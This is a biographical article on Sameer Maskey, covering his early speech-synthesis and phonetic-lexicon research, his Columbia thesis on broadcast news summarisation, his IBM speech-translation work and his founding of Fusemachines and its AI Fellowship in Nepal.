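# Sameer Maskey: speech researcher, Columbia teacher and founder of Fusemachines

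## His career in outline and his first speech research

Sameer Maskey is a computer scientist from Kathmandu who works on programs that turn speech into text, turn text into speech, and translate between languages. He is the founder and chief executive of Fusemachines, an AI company in New York whose shares have traded on the Nasdaq since October 2025. He also teaches at Columbia University, where he earned his doctorate in 2008. Before starting Fusemachines, he was a research scientist at IBM.

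### Posts and dates

Maskey grew up in Thamel, a district of Kathmandu, and left for the United States in 1998 on a full scholarship to Bates College in Maine, according to *From Thamel to Nasdaq*, a profile by the Nepali technology outlet ICT Samachar. His academic page at Columbia University lists a bachelor's in mathematics and physics from Bates in 2002, then a master's (2005) and a PhD (2008) in computer science from Columbia. Bates College's *Bates in the News* (2024) also lists him in the class of 2002.

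The profiles differ on when he joined IBM. ICT Samachar puts the job right after Bates and before the doctorate. Rana (2019), in *Sameer Maskey*, and Sijapati (2018), in *Meet the CEO on a mission to democratize Artificial Intelligence*, both published in the *Kathmandu Post*, put it after the doctorate. Maskey did the same in an interview whose transcript Fusemachines furnished to the US securities regulator as part of its *Form 8-K* (2025). The later date is almost certainly right for the staff post, though he was working with IBM people well before it. IBM owns the patent *Disfluency detection for a speech-to-speech translation system using phrase-level machine translation* (Maskey, Gao and Zhou, 2010), which was filed on 19 August 2006, when he was still a doctoral student.

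Maskey began teaching at Columbia while still working at IBM. Columbia's list of his courses starts with one on statistical methods for language processing in spring 2010, followed by another course in autumn 2012. Rana instead describes him as leaving IBM in 2013, founding Fusemachines and then returning to Columbia to teach.

His rank at Columbia also varies from page to page. The computer science page lists him as "Adj. Assistant Professor". His School of International and Public Affairs page, *Sameer Maskey*, has "Adjunct Associate Professor" at the top but "Assistant" in the text below, which still describes him as an IBM scientist. Bates used "associate" in 2024, so that is probably his current title and the "assistant" titles are out of date. At Fusemachines, he has also been interim finance chief since the previous finance chief left on 31 August 2026, according to Boardroom Alpha,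 a service that follows company filings.

### How he came to speech research

Bates had no computer science programme in the late 1990s, so Maskey looked for one elsewhere. According to ICT Samachar, he spent a semester of his first year studying computing at the University of London. He told Rana that he also wrote to professors across the United States asking them to take him on. Most would not accept a first-year student from outside a computer science department, but one in Alabama took him for a summer. He tried again the next year, and his email reached Alan W. Black, a speech researcher at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Rana also lists research stints at Caltech and Georgia Tech but gives no dates.

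In the acknowledgements of his doctoral thesis, *Automatic Broadcast News Speech Summarization*, Maskey (2008) names John Rhodes and Black as advisers from his undergraduate years. He credits Rhodes's course with turning him towards mathematics, and writes that without Black, "I probably would never have pursued a PhD in computer science". This is better evidence of Black's influence than a newspaper interview, because Maskey wrote it years before he had a company to promote.

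Black's field was speech synthesis, in which a computer turns written text into spoken audio. Bajracharya, Regmi and colleagues (2019), in *Building a Natural Sounding Text-to-Speech System for the Nepali Language*, divide the job into two stages. The first turns the text into a sequence of speech sounds and gives them prosody, meaning the pitch, loudness, timing and pauses that make "you're leaving" a statement or a question. The second turns the sequence into a sound wave. Their system does this by joining clips chosen from a large stock of recordings. A smaller system stores one clip for every transition between two sounds, so a language with *n* sounds needs at most *n*² clips, but the voice sounds robotic.

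A speech synthesiser looks up the sounds of a word in a phonetic lexicon, a list of words and their pronunciations. The entry for "prune" might read /p r uw n/. No lexicon holds every word, so for missing words the program uses letter-to-sound rules it has learned from the listed ones. Speech recognition, which turns recorded speech into written words, also needs pronunciations. Its output contains errors, and in 2008 Maskey still rated the accuracy of such programs as only fair.

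### The Nepali synthesiser

In his April 2026 letter to Fusemachines shareholders, *Letter from the CEO's Desk*, Maskey begins the story of his career with "building the first Nepali speech synthesizer at Carnegie Mellon University". He has told versions of this before. According to Rana's article, by the end of his third year of college, which would be 2001, he had finished a full system that spoke whatever Nepali text the user typed, as well as a small-scale Nepali-to-English speech translator. ICT Samachar dates the synthesiser to his second year, around 2000, and adds that he later showed it at the Nepal Academy of Science and Technology.

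Maskey plausibly did build a Nepali synthesiser of some kind. He was working with Black, and Bajracharya and colleagues followed *Building Synthetic Voices*, a manual by Black and Kevin Lenzo, to make their own Nepali voice nearly two decades later. But his publication list at Columbia starts in 2003 and has no paper on a synthesiser. The closest is a paper on phonetic lexicons, written with Black and Laura Tomokiyo of Cepstral, a Pittsburgh company. It doesn't mention a finished Nepali voice, but it does cite a collection of Nepali newspaper text dated 2001, which fits his account of when he was working on the language.

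As for "first", the other early projects on record all came later. *Nepali Voice Synthesis* was registered on SourceForge, a software-sharing site, on 8 November 2003. A staff profile at Kathmandu University lists a Nepali text-to-speech project in 2005–2006. Khadka, G.C. and colleagues (2023), in *Nepali Text-to-Speech Synthesis using Tacotron2 for Melspectrogram Generation*, begin their history of the subject with the lexicon work at Columbia, Carnegie Mellon and Cepstral. They then describe Bhasa Sanchar, a project in Nepal, as "a pioneering attempt from Nepal". That wording leaves room for an earlier system built abroad but does not credit Maskey with one. Bajracharya and colleagues leave him out of their short list of other Nepali systems, but the omission means little because they were mostly interested in what blind computer users could install in 2019.

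Maskey's own claim to be "first" is plausible, and nobody seems to have a better one, but no independent source has confirmed it.

Maskey published no listening test, so the quality of the voice can't be judged. Later groups tested theirs using the mean opinion score, in which volunteers rate clips from 1 to 5. Khadka and colleagues cite 3.2 for Bhasa Sanchar, 3.6 for an improved version from 2017, and only 2.78 for an early attempt with neural networks; their own network scored 4.03 for naturalness with 28 listeners. In *Impacts of Vocoder Selection on Tacotron-based Nepali Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, Chhetri, Dahal and Poudyal (2025) reported 4.245 on a public set of recordings and 2.885 on a male voice. The listeners and sentences differed between studies, so the scores are only roughly comparable. By January 2026, researchers had moved on to copying a particular person's voice from a small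 amount of audio, the subject of *Neural Multi-Speaker Voice Cloning for Nepali in Low-Resource Settings* (2026).

### Building a pronunciation list from scratch

The lexicon paper is the part of this early work that anyone can check. Maskey, Black and Tomokiyo presented *Bootstrapping Phonetic Lexicons for New Languages* at a conference in South Korea in 2004. Speech programs need a phonetic lexicon, but most languages had none, and writing one by hand is slow. In their method, a native speaker transcribes a few hundred words, then the computer predicts the rest in batches and the speaker corrects the predictions.

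1. Collect a large body of text and take the 200 to 500 most frequent words as seed words, plus enough others to cover every letter of the script.
2. Ask a native speaker for the pronunciation of each seed word, and have the computer learn a first set of letter-to-sound rules from the answers.
3. Take the next most frequent words, in small batches at first because the early rules are poor, and predict their pronunciations.
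4. Score each prediction for confidence. Those that score high enough go straight into the lexicon.
5. Show the remaining predictions to the native speaker, who corrects them where necessary. Add these words too, learn the rules again from the larger lexicon, and return to step 3.

Frequent words come first because a small number of them make up a large share of any text. In the *Wall Street Journal*, the 250 most common words account for more than half of all words.

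The confidence score in step 4 has two parts. The first rests on the assumption that words with similar spellings tend to sound alike. The program looks through the lexicon for the words that share the longest run of letters, in order though not necessarily adjacent, with the new word *w*. If that run has length *q*, the spelling score is

$$C_o = \frac{2q}{|w| + \text{average length of the similar words}}$$

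The paper's example is "rune". Six words in the lexicon contain all four of its letters in order: prunes, pruned, brunei, prune, brunet and gruneich. Their average length is 6.17 letters, which gives a score of 8 / (4 + 6.17), or 0.787, compared with 1 for an identical word.

The second score, *C*ₚ, compares sounds, because words with similar spellings, such as "cough" and "though", can be pronounced differently. It counts the three-sound sequences that the predicted pronunciation shares with each similar word, and gives less weight to a match at a different position. The predicted pronunciation of "rune", /r uw n/, is a single such sequence. All six similar words contain it, but one place later because each begins with an extra consonant, so the formula counts each match as a half. Adjusted for the length of each pronunciation, the average is 0.247.

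A word enters the lexicon unchecked only if both its scores clear thresholds that the user sets. Maskey and colleagues give "rune" as an example of a prediction to accept, using thresholds slightly below its scores. With the thresholds they report for English after the twelfth round, 0.8 and 0.4, "rune" would have gone to the checker.

They tested the method on English, German and Nepali. English and German already had good lexicons, so they used the existing lexicon in place of a native speaker. Only Nepali had a human annotator. The accuracies below are for running words, where a word counts each time it occurs; the Nepali figures cover only words not yet in the lexicon.

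| Language | Text | Who corrected the guesses | Seed words | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* | Carnegie Mellon Pronouncing Dictionary | 250 | just over 55% | 94.31% |
| German | Online newspapers | CELEX, an existing lexicon | 350 | 35% | 90% |
| Nepali | Over 1 million words of daily newspapers | A native speaker | 350 | 69.8% | 94.6% |

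English needed 23 rounds and 16,000 entries to reach that level, though its accuracy had already passed 90% with 4,000 entries. When each distinct word counted only once, so that rare words weighed as much as common ones, accuracy fell to 87.23% for English and to 80.67% at best for German.

Maskey and his colleagues acknowledge that Nepali was the easier case because its script, Devanagari, follows pronunciation closely. But one sign for the vowel /iy/ can be written before a consonant and pronounced after it, so the rules had to mark such characters explicitly. The whole lexicon took about two weeks and was, by their account, the first for Nepali.

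The Nepali numbers are less certain than the English ones because there was no separate test set. The team instead checked about 100 words by hand in each round, which leaves a margin of error of roughly five percentage points either way. The confidence scores let only about 12 words in every hundred through without review, and roughly one in twelve of those was wrong. Most of the saved work must have come from the learned rules, since an annotator only has to approve a correct guess. The amount of time saved is unknown because nobody timed an annotator working without the program.

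### Honours, committees and patents

The lexicon paper was also nominated for best student paper at the International Conference on Spoken Language Processing in 2004, according to Maskey's own publication list. The nomination is the only honour on his Columbia page, and the list does not mention a prize.

The same page lists many unpaid academic roles, nearly all of them between 2008 and 2013. For the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly society for language technology, he reviewed papers in 2010 and 2012, sat on the review committees of two conferences (2011 and 2012) and gave a tutorial in 2011. He was on the programme committee of ASRU, a speech recognition workshop, in 2009 and chaired a session at COLING, a large language technology conference, in 2010. He also reviewed for the speech conferences ICASSP and Interspeech and for several journals, including *Computer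 Speech and Language*. Such service is ordinary for an active researcher, and the list stops at about the time he went into business. Columbia SIPA also lists him as a member of the International Speech Communication Association, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers and the research society Sigma Xi.

By 2012, Maskey had listed 22 papers, not counting his thesis. A database of computer science authors lists at least 25 under his name between 2003 and 2015.

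The patent list on Maskey's Columbia page is out of date, with nine filings marked "pending/granted". Patent Leaderboard's *Sameer Maskey*, which uses US patent office data up to the end of 2025, lists thirteen patents granted between 2010 and 2018: eleven under IBM, one under AT&T and one under Microsoft. These cover fewer than thirteen separate inventions, since four share one title, about predicting a person's taste in music from biometric readings, and two share another. That leaves nine titles, all with co-inventors. The AT&T patent, *System and method of using meta-data in speech processing* (Bacchiani, Maskey and colleagues, 2011), goes back to an application that AT&T filed in October 2003, early in his time at Columbia.

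## Research at Columbia and IBM

Julia Hirschberg, a speech scientist, supervised Maskey's doctorate at Columbia, where he moved from producing speech to summarizing it. His 2008 thesis presents ConciseSpeech, a program that cuts a television news story to about 30% of its length. Its summaries are extractive, made up of segments selected from the original. Maskey chose not to have the program write new sentences, partly because errors in the transcripts would disrupt the grammatical analysis this required, and partly because the speaker's own voice would be lost.

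### Summarising from sound

Programs that summarised written news already existed, including Columbia's NewsBlaster. They relied on text with sentences and paragraphs, but a recording is an unbroken stream of sound in which people hesitate, repeat themselves and correct themselves mid-sentence. Speech recognition software also makes errors. In one of Maskey's examples, it turned "step", "York" and "all" into "hip", "work" and "call". Without "York", a program looking for place names will miss New York City, and names are among the better signs that a sentence matters.

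A recording carries pitch, loudness and changes of speaker, none of which a transcript shows. In *From Text Summarization to Speech Summarization*, McKeown, Hirschberg and colleagues, including Maskey, argued that such clues could help a program decide what to keep in a summary.

There was no standard collection of summarised broadcasts, so Maskey built two from CNN Headline News. The first has 216 stories, and one person chose the summary sentences. The second has 447 stories and several annotators. Two of them marked sentences independently and agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A program judged against one person's choices therefore can't be expected to come close to a perfect score.

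### How ConciseSpeech works

The program first divides the recognised words into sentences, using a detector from another laboratory that had an error rate of 57% on such transcripts. Maskey and a fellow student, Andrew Rosenberg, also tried dividing the words at pauses or at the ends of intonational phrases, which are short stretches of speech marked off by pitch and timing. They compared the three methods by F-measure, which combines precision (the share of selected segments that belong in the summary) with recall (the share of the right segments that the program found). Intonational phrases scored 0.516, sentences 0.434 and the better of two pause lengths 0.432. ConciseSpeech still used sentences, because Maskey didn't know whether people could follow a string of phrases.

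To remove hesitations, he drew on the method in his IBM patent with Yuqing Gao and Bowen Zhou, which treats the task as translating messy English into clean English. Given "I want to buy three glasses no five cups of tea", the program should label "three glasses" as a repair and "no" as a filler. On telephone conversations it scored 0.976 for fillers and 0.797 for repetitions, but only 0.401 for repairs. He could not use it outside IBM, so he used a slightly different version in the news summariser. That version improved the summaries by less than 1%, probably because newsreaders mostly read from scripts.

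Next, the program computes four kinds of features for each sentence. The word features include the number of names and how distinctive the vocabulary is. For prosody, the program measures pitch, loudness, speaking rate and duration. Structural features record where the sentence comes in the programme and whether an anchor, a reporter or someone else is speaking. The last kind, discourse, is a single score for how much of sentence *i* is new:

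$$S(i) = \frac{n_i}{d} - \frac{s_i}{t-d}$$

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of nouns in the sentence that are new to the story, *s*ᵢ the number that have already appeared, *d* the number of different nouns in the story and *t* the total number of nouns, counting repeats. Suppose a story has 20 nouns, 12 of them different. A sentence with three new nouns and one old one scores 3/12 − 1/8, or 0.125.

A Bayesian network then turns the features into a probability that the sentence belongs in the summary. In this statistical model, each feature depends on only a few others, so the program can learn the probabilities from a modest number of human-labelled examples. A second score measures how closely the sentence matches the most distinctive words of the whole story. ConciseSpeech combines the two scores with equal weights, which Maskey set by hand.

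Finally, the program selects sentences in order of rank, taking only the highest-scoring one from any group of similar sentences. It stops at the length the user asked for and puts the chosen sentences back in their original order.

### Allowing for misheard words

Recognition errors can hide the fact that two sentences repeat each other. Maskey used the confidence score that a recogniser attaches to each word to reduce this problem. His example compares "dan rather reporting" with "dan radar reporting cnn", where the recogniser has transcribed the newsreader's surname as "radar", with a confidence of only 0.3.

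| Word | Count in first sentence | Weighted | Count in second sentence | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dan | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| rather | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| reporting | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| radar | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| cnn | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Cosine similarity treats each column as a vector. It multiplies the two sentences' entries word by word, adds up the products and divides the sum by the product of the two vectors' lengths. Plain counts give 2 / (√3 × √4), or 0.577. The weighted entries give 1.54 / (√2.45 × √2.73), or 0.595. The similarity rises because the doubtful "radar" contributes less to the difference between the sentences. But if the name had been heard correctly, plain counts would have given 0.866, so the weighting recovers only a small part of the loss.

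Maskey and Sasha Blair-Goldensohn used a program to group 1,841 news documents by topic and scored the groups from 0 to 1. Confidence weighting raised the score from 0.72 to 0.731, while the score with human-made transcripts was 0.928.

### Summaries without a transcript

Maskey also tested whether a program could choose sentences for a summary without knowing any of their words. He trained Bayesian networks on the first CNN collection and evaluated them by tenfold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data is used to test a model trained on the rest. The baseline took the first 23% of each story's sentences, the average length of the human summaries.

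| Method | Precision | Recall | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening sentences | 0.430 | 0.429 | 0.429 |
| Prosody only | 0.443 | 0.495 | 0.468 |
| Words only | 0.443 | 0.542 | 0.487 |

Prosody and programme structure together reached 0.50, and all four kinds of features together reached 0.54. In *Comparing lexical, acoustic/prosodic, structural and discourse features for speech summarization*, Maskey and Hirschberg (2005) had likewise concluded that prosody and structure were enough for a "good" summariser when no transcript was available.

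The word-based and prosody-based models also tended to pick the same sentences, with a correlation of 0.74. Maskey took this as evidence that how people say something reflects its importance. But the models may have agreed largely because both chose long sentences. Duration, which counted as prosody, was the most useful single feature, and the number of words came second.

A second experiment used a hidden Markov model, which finds the most likely sequence of "keep" and "drop" decisions for the sentences in a story, with each decision depending on the one before. In *Summarizing Speech Without Text Using Hidden Markov Models*, Maskey and Hirschberg (2006) gave the model twelve measurements of pitch, loudness, speaking rate and duration for each sentence. They split each story into quarters so that the model could also learn the effect of a sentence's position. After training on 197 stories,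 the model scored an F-measure of 0.41 on 19 others, compared with 0.24 for picking sentences at random.

That result is weaker than it looks. Recall was 0.95, but precision was only 0.26. Random picking had a precision of 0.23, which suggests that a little under a quarter of the sentences belonged in the summaries. On that basis, the model kept about five sentences in six, and keeping every sentence would have scored about 0.37. Maskey and Hirschberg argued that recall matters more than precision here, but a summary that keeps most of the story does little to shorten it. The Bayesian network is better evidence because it kept only about a quarter of the sentences.

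Both experiments relied on people to mark where sentences began and ended. Both also used news, where prosody seems unusually helpful. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2007) found in *A comparative study on speech summarization of broadcast news and lecture speech* that prosody and structure mattered more for news than for lectures, because of how anchors and reporters speak and the usual order of a news story.

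### Testing the finished system

For the final test, Maskey trained ConciseSpeech on 90% of the second collection and tested it on the rest. He scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures the overlap between a machine's summary and a person's. ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that both contain in the same order. The baseline this time was the first 30% of each story.

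| System | ROUGE-2, annotator 1 | ROUGE-2, annotator 2 | ROUGE-L, annotator 1 | ROUGE-L, annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening sentences | 0.402 | 0.385 | 0.505 | 0.469 |
| ConciseSpeech, recognised speech | 0.487 | 0.431 | 0.629 | 0.555 |
| The same, with speaker roles, soundbites and commercials | 0.493 | 0.437 | 0.634 | 0.561 |
| ConciseSpeech, human transcripts | 0.664 | 0.524 | 0.720 | 0.580 |

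The system learned from annotator 1's choices, so annotator 2's are a fairer test. Measured against annotator 2's choices, the ROUGE-2 gain over the baseline was still clear, but about half as large as against annotator 1's. One chapter of the thesis covers detecting speaker roles, soundbites and commercials, which added almost nothing to the system's performance.

Maskey also recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate summaries of 16 stories from 1 to 5. At least five people rated each summary. Summaries made of a story's opening sentences averaged 2.32, and ConciseSpeech's averaged 2.94. Maskey reported a further 16% improvement when ConciseSpeech used human transcripts. If he meant 16% of the scale, as he did elsewhere, the average would be about 3.7. The raters had almost no preference between those summaries and a human annotator's.

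Better sentence selection may not fully explain the gap between 2.32 and 2.94. In the samples printed in the thesis, some baseline summaries contain stray marks where the recogniser had failed, while ConciseSpeech's versions are tidier and have capital letters. Neither system could correct misrecognised words, so in both summaries the man on trial for murder in Paris is "power lunch that jekyll" instead of Carlos the Jackal.

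### Limits, and what came afterwards

In his conclusion, Maskey names the lack of grammatical analysis as one of ConciseSpeech's biggest limitations. The system could keep or drop a long sentence but could not shorten or rewrite it. He also regrets working with whole sentences when intonational phrases had scored better. He had trained and tuned everything on broadcast news, so he warns that it might not work as well on talk shows, live broadcasts or documentaries.

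An extension answered requests such as finding a person's statements on a topic. To improve its searches, Maskey built NE-NET, a network of about 7 million linked topics taken from Wikipedia. It raised the share of relevant documents among the first 100 returned from 6.4% to 18.8%, but lowered the share among the first five from 31.6% to 24.2%. NE-NET could show that two names were connected but not how.

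Later systems overcame the first limitation by writing their summaries instead of extracting them. *Summarizing Speech*, a 2025 survey by Retkowski, Züfle and colleagues, describes how extraction stayed dominant for years after Maskey's work, while deep learning gradually made generated sentences more fluent. By 2025 most systems generated their summaries, which people tend to prefer to extracted ones for speech. Some systems transcribe the recording and pass the text to a language model, while others use a single model to produce the summary directly from the audio. Neither approach needs a researcher to list features such as pitch range or speaker role by hand.

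The survey *Summarizing Speech* cites Maskey's 2005 paper with Hirschberg under "Early Work", as one of three examples of systems that had begun to use features specific to speech. His methods are now part of the field's history, but the problems he worked on remain. According to the survey, recognition errors still hold back systems that start from a transcript, and these systems often lose the prosody.

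### Translating speech at IBM

After his doctorate, Maskey worked at IBM's T.J. Watson Research Center in Yorktown Heights, New York. His main papers from IBM are about speech-to-speech translation, in which a system recognises speech in one language, translates it and speaks the result in another. The US defence research agency DARPA funded the work through TRANSTAC, a programme on translation systems for tactical use. The programme's 2010 evaluation included English and Pashto, a language of Afghanistan. Maskey also kept up his interest in summarisation, and gave a conference tutorial on it with Ani Nenkova and Yang Liu in 2011.

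A translation system for use in the field has to be fast and use little memory. Zhou and Gao had built a translation engine to meet both needs, and the hesitation remover described in Maskey's thesis ran on it, processing a thousand sentences in under a second. The memory a system needs also depends on the size of its phrase table, the list of phrases and their translations. The system builds this table from word alignments, which match the words in a sentence to the words in its translation.

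Maskey's part was to improve the alignments. Pashto puts the verb after the object, so matching words are often far apart, and DARPA's training data contained just over 100,000 sentence pairs. An alignment program also produces different links depending on which language it starts from. Keeping only the links found in both directions (the intersection) is reliable but leaves out many correct ones, while keeping all of them (the union) lets in more errors. Researchers had rules of thumb for choosing a set of links between these two extremes, but most of these rules could combine only two alignments at a time.

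Maskey, Rennie and Zhou (2010), in *A Power Mean Based Algorithm for Combining Multiple Alignment Tables*, replaced the rules with a formula that takes any number of alignments:

$$S_p(a_1, \ldots, a_n) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} a_k^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

For a given pair of words, *a*ₖ is 1 if alignment *k* links them and 0 if it doesn't. If only one of two alignments has the link, the formula gives 0.5^(1/*p*), which is about 0.001 when *p* is 0.1, 0.5 when *p* is 1, and 0.93 when *p* is 10. As *p* approaches zero, the result approaches the intersection of the alignments, where a link counts only if every alignment has it. As *p* grows without limit, the result approaches the union, where one alignment is enough.

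The method also gives each alignment a weight, and *p* can change which link scores higher. Suppose three alignments have weights 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, and only the first contains link A, while the other two contain link B. With *p* at 1, B scores 0.200 and A scores 0.133, because the two smaller weights add up to more than the largest. With *p* at 4, A scores 0.304 and B scores 0.282. The program ranks the links by score and accepts them from the top if they pass a check on neighbouring words. It chooses *p* and the weights by searching for the best match with 150 sentences that people had aligned by hand.

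The intersection had an F-measure of 0.598, the union 0.659 and the better of two standard rules 0.689. The power mean reached 0.698 with two alignments and 0.728 with five. One of the five came from cutting Pashto words to their first few letters, and another from rearranging the English into Pashto word order. These scores appear to come from the same 150 sentences used for tuning, so the translations are a better test.

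Maskey and colleagues scored the translations with BLEU, which compares a translation with a human one by the short word sequences they share. From English into Pashto, using five alignments raised the test-set score to 12.1 out of 100, from 10.9 with the most common rule. From Pashto into English, the score stayed at 12.0. They suggest that the English side was already robust because they had 1.4 million sentences for training a model of good English. The phrase table for translating into Pashto also shrank by 7.1%.

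Maskey, Rennie and Zhou followed up the same year with *Combining Many Alignments for Speech to Speech Translation*, in which they generated 200 alignments and combined up to 17 of them. The set of 17 gained 2.18 BLEU points on one Pashto test and 0.81 on another, over a stronger baseline, with a phrase table 19.2% smaller. Translation into English again barely changed. The combination with the best F-measure used only 11 alignments and did not give the best translations, perhaps because 150 sentences were too few to tune so many weights.

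Maskey also co-wrote *Finding What Matters in Questions* (2013), a five-author paper on question answering led by Xiaoqiang Luo. When it was published, Maskey was leaving research at IBM to start a company.

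## Founding Fusemachines and training AI engineers in Nepal

Maskey quit IBM in January 2013, after about five years. He said in AIwire's *CEO Demonstrates the Power of Education* that he liked the job but wanted his own company. He chose a product by asking himself what he already knew how to make, and settled on a dialogue system, a program that answers questions in ordinary language. He wrote the first version at home. He said it took him 20 days in Republica's *Nepal can undergo economic transformation through digital economy*, an interview from early 2024.

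Accounts of why Maskey founded the company differ slightly. According to Sijapati, he wanted his research to have more impact. He told Republica that he was thinking about how machines could make life easier, and that the name is short for phrases like "Fusing Machines with Humans". Glocal Khabar's *Story of Fusemachines Nepal* says he left a well-paid job to produce Nepali engineers who could compete with anyone.

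The Nepali side of the business came first. The technology site TechLekh dates it to 2011, when Maskey, still at IBM, founded a company called Parakhi in Kathmandu. He hired new graduates, who collected data on the city's hotels and restaurants while he taught them machine learning. Parakhi later became Fusemachines Nepal, a subcontractor to the New York firm.

### From answering calls to supplying engineers

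The dialogue system was meant for call centres, where people could wait on hold for 20 to 40 minutes. New York City's government bought it in 2013. A December 2017 Columbia University article, *NYC company, with an assist from Columbia online teaching, is training AI*, names the customer as the city's Small Business Services department, and an old Columbia SIPA staff page describes the city as one of the company's biggest clients. All accounts of the deal seem to come from Maskey or people close to him, and none gives the price or the number of calls the software handled.

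The sale went through quickly because Mayor Michael Bloomberg was in his last year in office and his administration wanted the system running before he left. Maskey told AIwire that this "gave a completely false sense of how difficult sales is". The next three years were hard. The company had already developed 10 to 12 other products without getting any of them ready for the market, according to TechLekh. In 2015 it released software for sales teams that searched the web for signs that a business was about to buy something and ranked the likely customers. Justworks and Smartling were among the American firms that used it.

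During the same years Fusemachines began building custom AI systems, and Maskey credits this work with much of the company's growth. In B360's *AI Entrepreneur* (2018), he described a business he called "AI as a Service", in which the company trained young engineers and then hired them. About half worked on its own products, and the rest worked for client companies that couldn't find AI staff. In 2018 Fusemachines bought Rake, a recruitment platform, to expand this side of the business.

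Most of Fusemachines' engineers were in Kathmandu, but Maskey said in the same interview that the company had never done business with a Nepali company. Contracts there were small, he said, and he had heard that Nepali companies paid late. Fusemachines was about to take on its first Nepali client.

The staff figures for the end of 2024 come from a market-data site, Stock Analysis' *Fusemachines Inc. (FUSE)*, and those for the end of 2025 come from Fusemachines' prospectus, *Registration Statement (Form S-1)* (2026).

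| Date | Staff | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | 80 engineers, more than 85% of them in Nepal | Columbia University |
| December 2019 | 200 people in Nepal, in all jobs | Rana |
| Early 2024 | Nearly 500 in all, up to 300 of them in Nepal | Republica |
| December 2024 | 364 in all, 317 of them full-time | Stock Analysis |
| December 2025 | More than 270 full-time | Fusemachines |

In August 2026 Fusemachines' website still advertised "400+" employees. The prospectus gives a lower figure that excludes part-time staff, but the company had only 47 of them a year earlier, too few to explain the difference. Contractors might explain it. The prospectus figure is safer to use because a company can be liable for misstatements in a prospectus.

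### How the AI Fellowship works

At first Maskey trained the engineers himself, in Kathmandu or over Skype from New York before dawn. Teaching sometimes took 80% of his time. The people he had trained then taught the next hires, but this was still too slow. So in January 2017 the company started the AI Fellowship, with 25 free places in Kathmandu.

More than 400 people applied, and Fusemachines chose 27 by exam and interview. Fourteen of the 27 already worked for other companies, including competitors. Maskey told B360 that paying to train other companies' employees had put Fusemachines "in a fix", but that it kept its promise to choose on merit.

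The first fellows studied Columbia's MicroMasters in AI, an online programme of four graduate-level courses in artificial intelligence, machine learning, robotics and computer animation. The courses covered a quarter of the coursework for a Columbia master's in computer science. Fusemachines engineers mentored the fellows. Maskey hired Rennie, his co-author on the word-alignment papers at IBM, to run the fellowship and the company's research. Fellows and engineers built speech recognisers and image-captioning programs from scratch. One fellow wanted to use drones to fly medicine to villages that took two days to reach overland, and Maskey approved the project although drones were not part of the company's business plan.

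Fusemachines later made its own course, with a team of about 20 engineers plus writers, animators and camera crews. Rojesh Shikhrakar, who taught on it in 2019, describes the sequence in *AI Fellowship Program Nepal*. Fellows began with the mathematics and computer science they needed, moved on to machine learning and deep learning, and then specialised in computer vision or language processing. They finished with a real-world project under a company mentor. The second round lasted a year, according to TechLekh. The course now takes six months.

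Fusemachines used to require applicants to have a bachelor's degree, but by 2024 it was accepting people without one and testing their mathematics, programming and machine learning instead. Maskey told Republica that thousands applied for 25 to 30 places.

Registration for the 2025 round in Nepal opened in early March. The Himalayan Times described the program as a six-month course for IT students, professionals and enthusiasts with a background in programming, mathematics, computer science or software development. Applicants went through several stages of selection, and the course led to the company's own certificate, called a Microdegree. The 2026 round took 100 fellows, according to ICT Frame's *Fusemachines Launches 9th AI Fellowship 2026* (2026). It combined online lessons with in-person practical sessions and covered subjects including generative AI.

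Fellows pay nothing. In 2018 Maskey put the cost at about $1,300 per student in fees, and $40,000 to $50,000 for a cohort of 25 in each city. In Nepal, the British aid programme UKaid Skills for Employment helped support the fellowship for about two years before the 2022 round. Fusemachines offered 100 places that year (Fusemachines, 2022).

Less information is available about what fellows do afterwards. In 2018 Maskey said that about half of each cohort were graduating students, and that these were the ones the company hired. ICT Frame mentions other fellows at technology companies, start-ups, research institutions and public bodies, but gives no numbers.

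The company has also run less selective courses. Its AI Shikshya ("education") campaign, which began in 2019, brought AI teaching to Nepali colleges such as Herald and Patan. Maskey said in ICT Frame's *Why is it Important for Everyone to Learn AI Technology?* (2021) that hundreds of students were taking it. Kathmandu University became a partner in November 2022. AI to Go, a short course for people without a technical background, cost 7,000 rupees. Maskey said it might suit a bank employee who has to understand how a loan application could be automated but doesn't have to build the system.

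### How many fellows, and where

Estimates of the total number of fellows vary. PYMNTS's *From Kathmandu to AI Frontiers* reported more than 800 in 12 countries in April 2024. Less than two years later, Fusemachines put the figure at more than 1,200, also in 12 countries. The April 2026 prospectus gives only "hundreds" of certified fellows, in the United States, Nepal and the Dominican Republic.

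These numbers are consistent if many people started the course without earning a certificate, or if the larger total includes other kinds of training. But an increase of 400 is hard to explain with rounds of 25 to 30, even including the 2026 round of 100. In 2017, Maskey expected to place 2,000 engineers within three to five years, and all the figures are well below that.

At the time, he also planned to offer 25 fellowships each in the Dominican Republic, in Rwanda and at smaller New York colleges, including Baruch, Hunter and Pace. The Dominican programme, the best documented of the three, had begun by 2018. In 2023 Fusemachines opened a round to applicants from the Dominican Republic and eight other Latin American countries.

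The evidence for training in Rwanda is less clear. Fusemachines (2018) listed Rwanda among the places where the company had already trained students, and Maskey still named it in 2021 as a country where the company offered AI education. An undated company page, *AI Education Program*, includes Rwanda and Burkina Faso in a count of more than 700 certified fellows. The prospectus mentions neither country. Fusemachines probably did some training in Rwanda, but on a small scale.

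Maskey told B360 that in New York the company was recruiting at "lower tier schools" whose good students could not afford better ones. The prospectus confirms that some fellows trained in the United States but does not break them down by college.

In September 2018 the company announced a much larger plan to offer 10,000 scholarships for an introductory course that would feed into the fellowship. Fusemachines' list of press releases has no later headline about the plan, so it seems to have faded, and it's unclear how many people took part.

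### Teaching at Columbia

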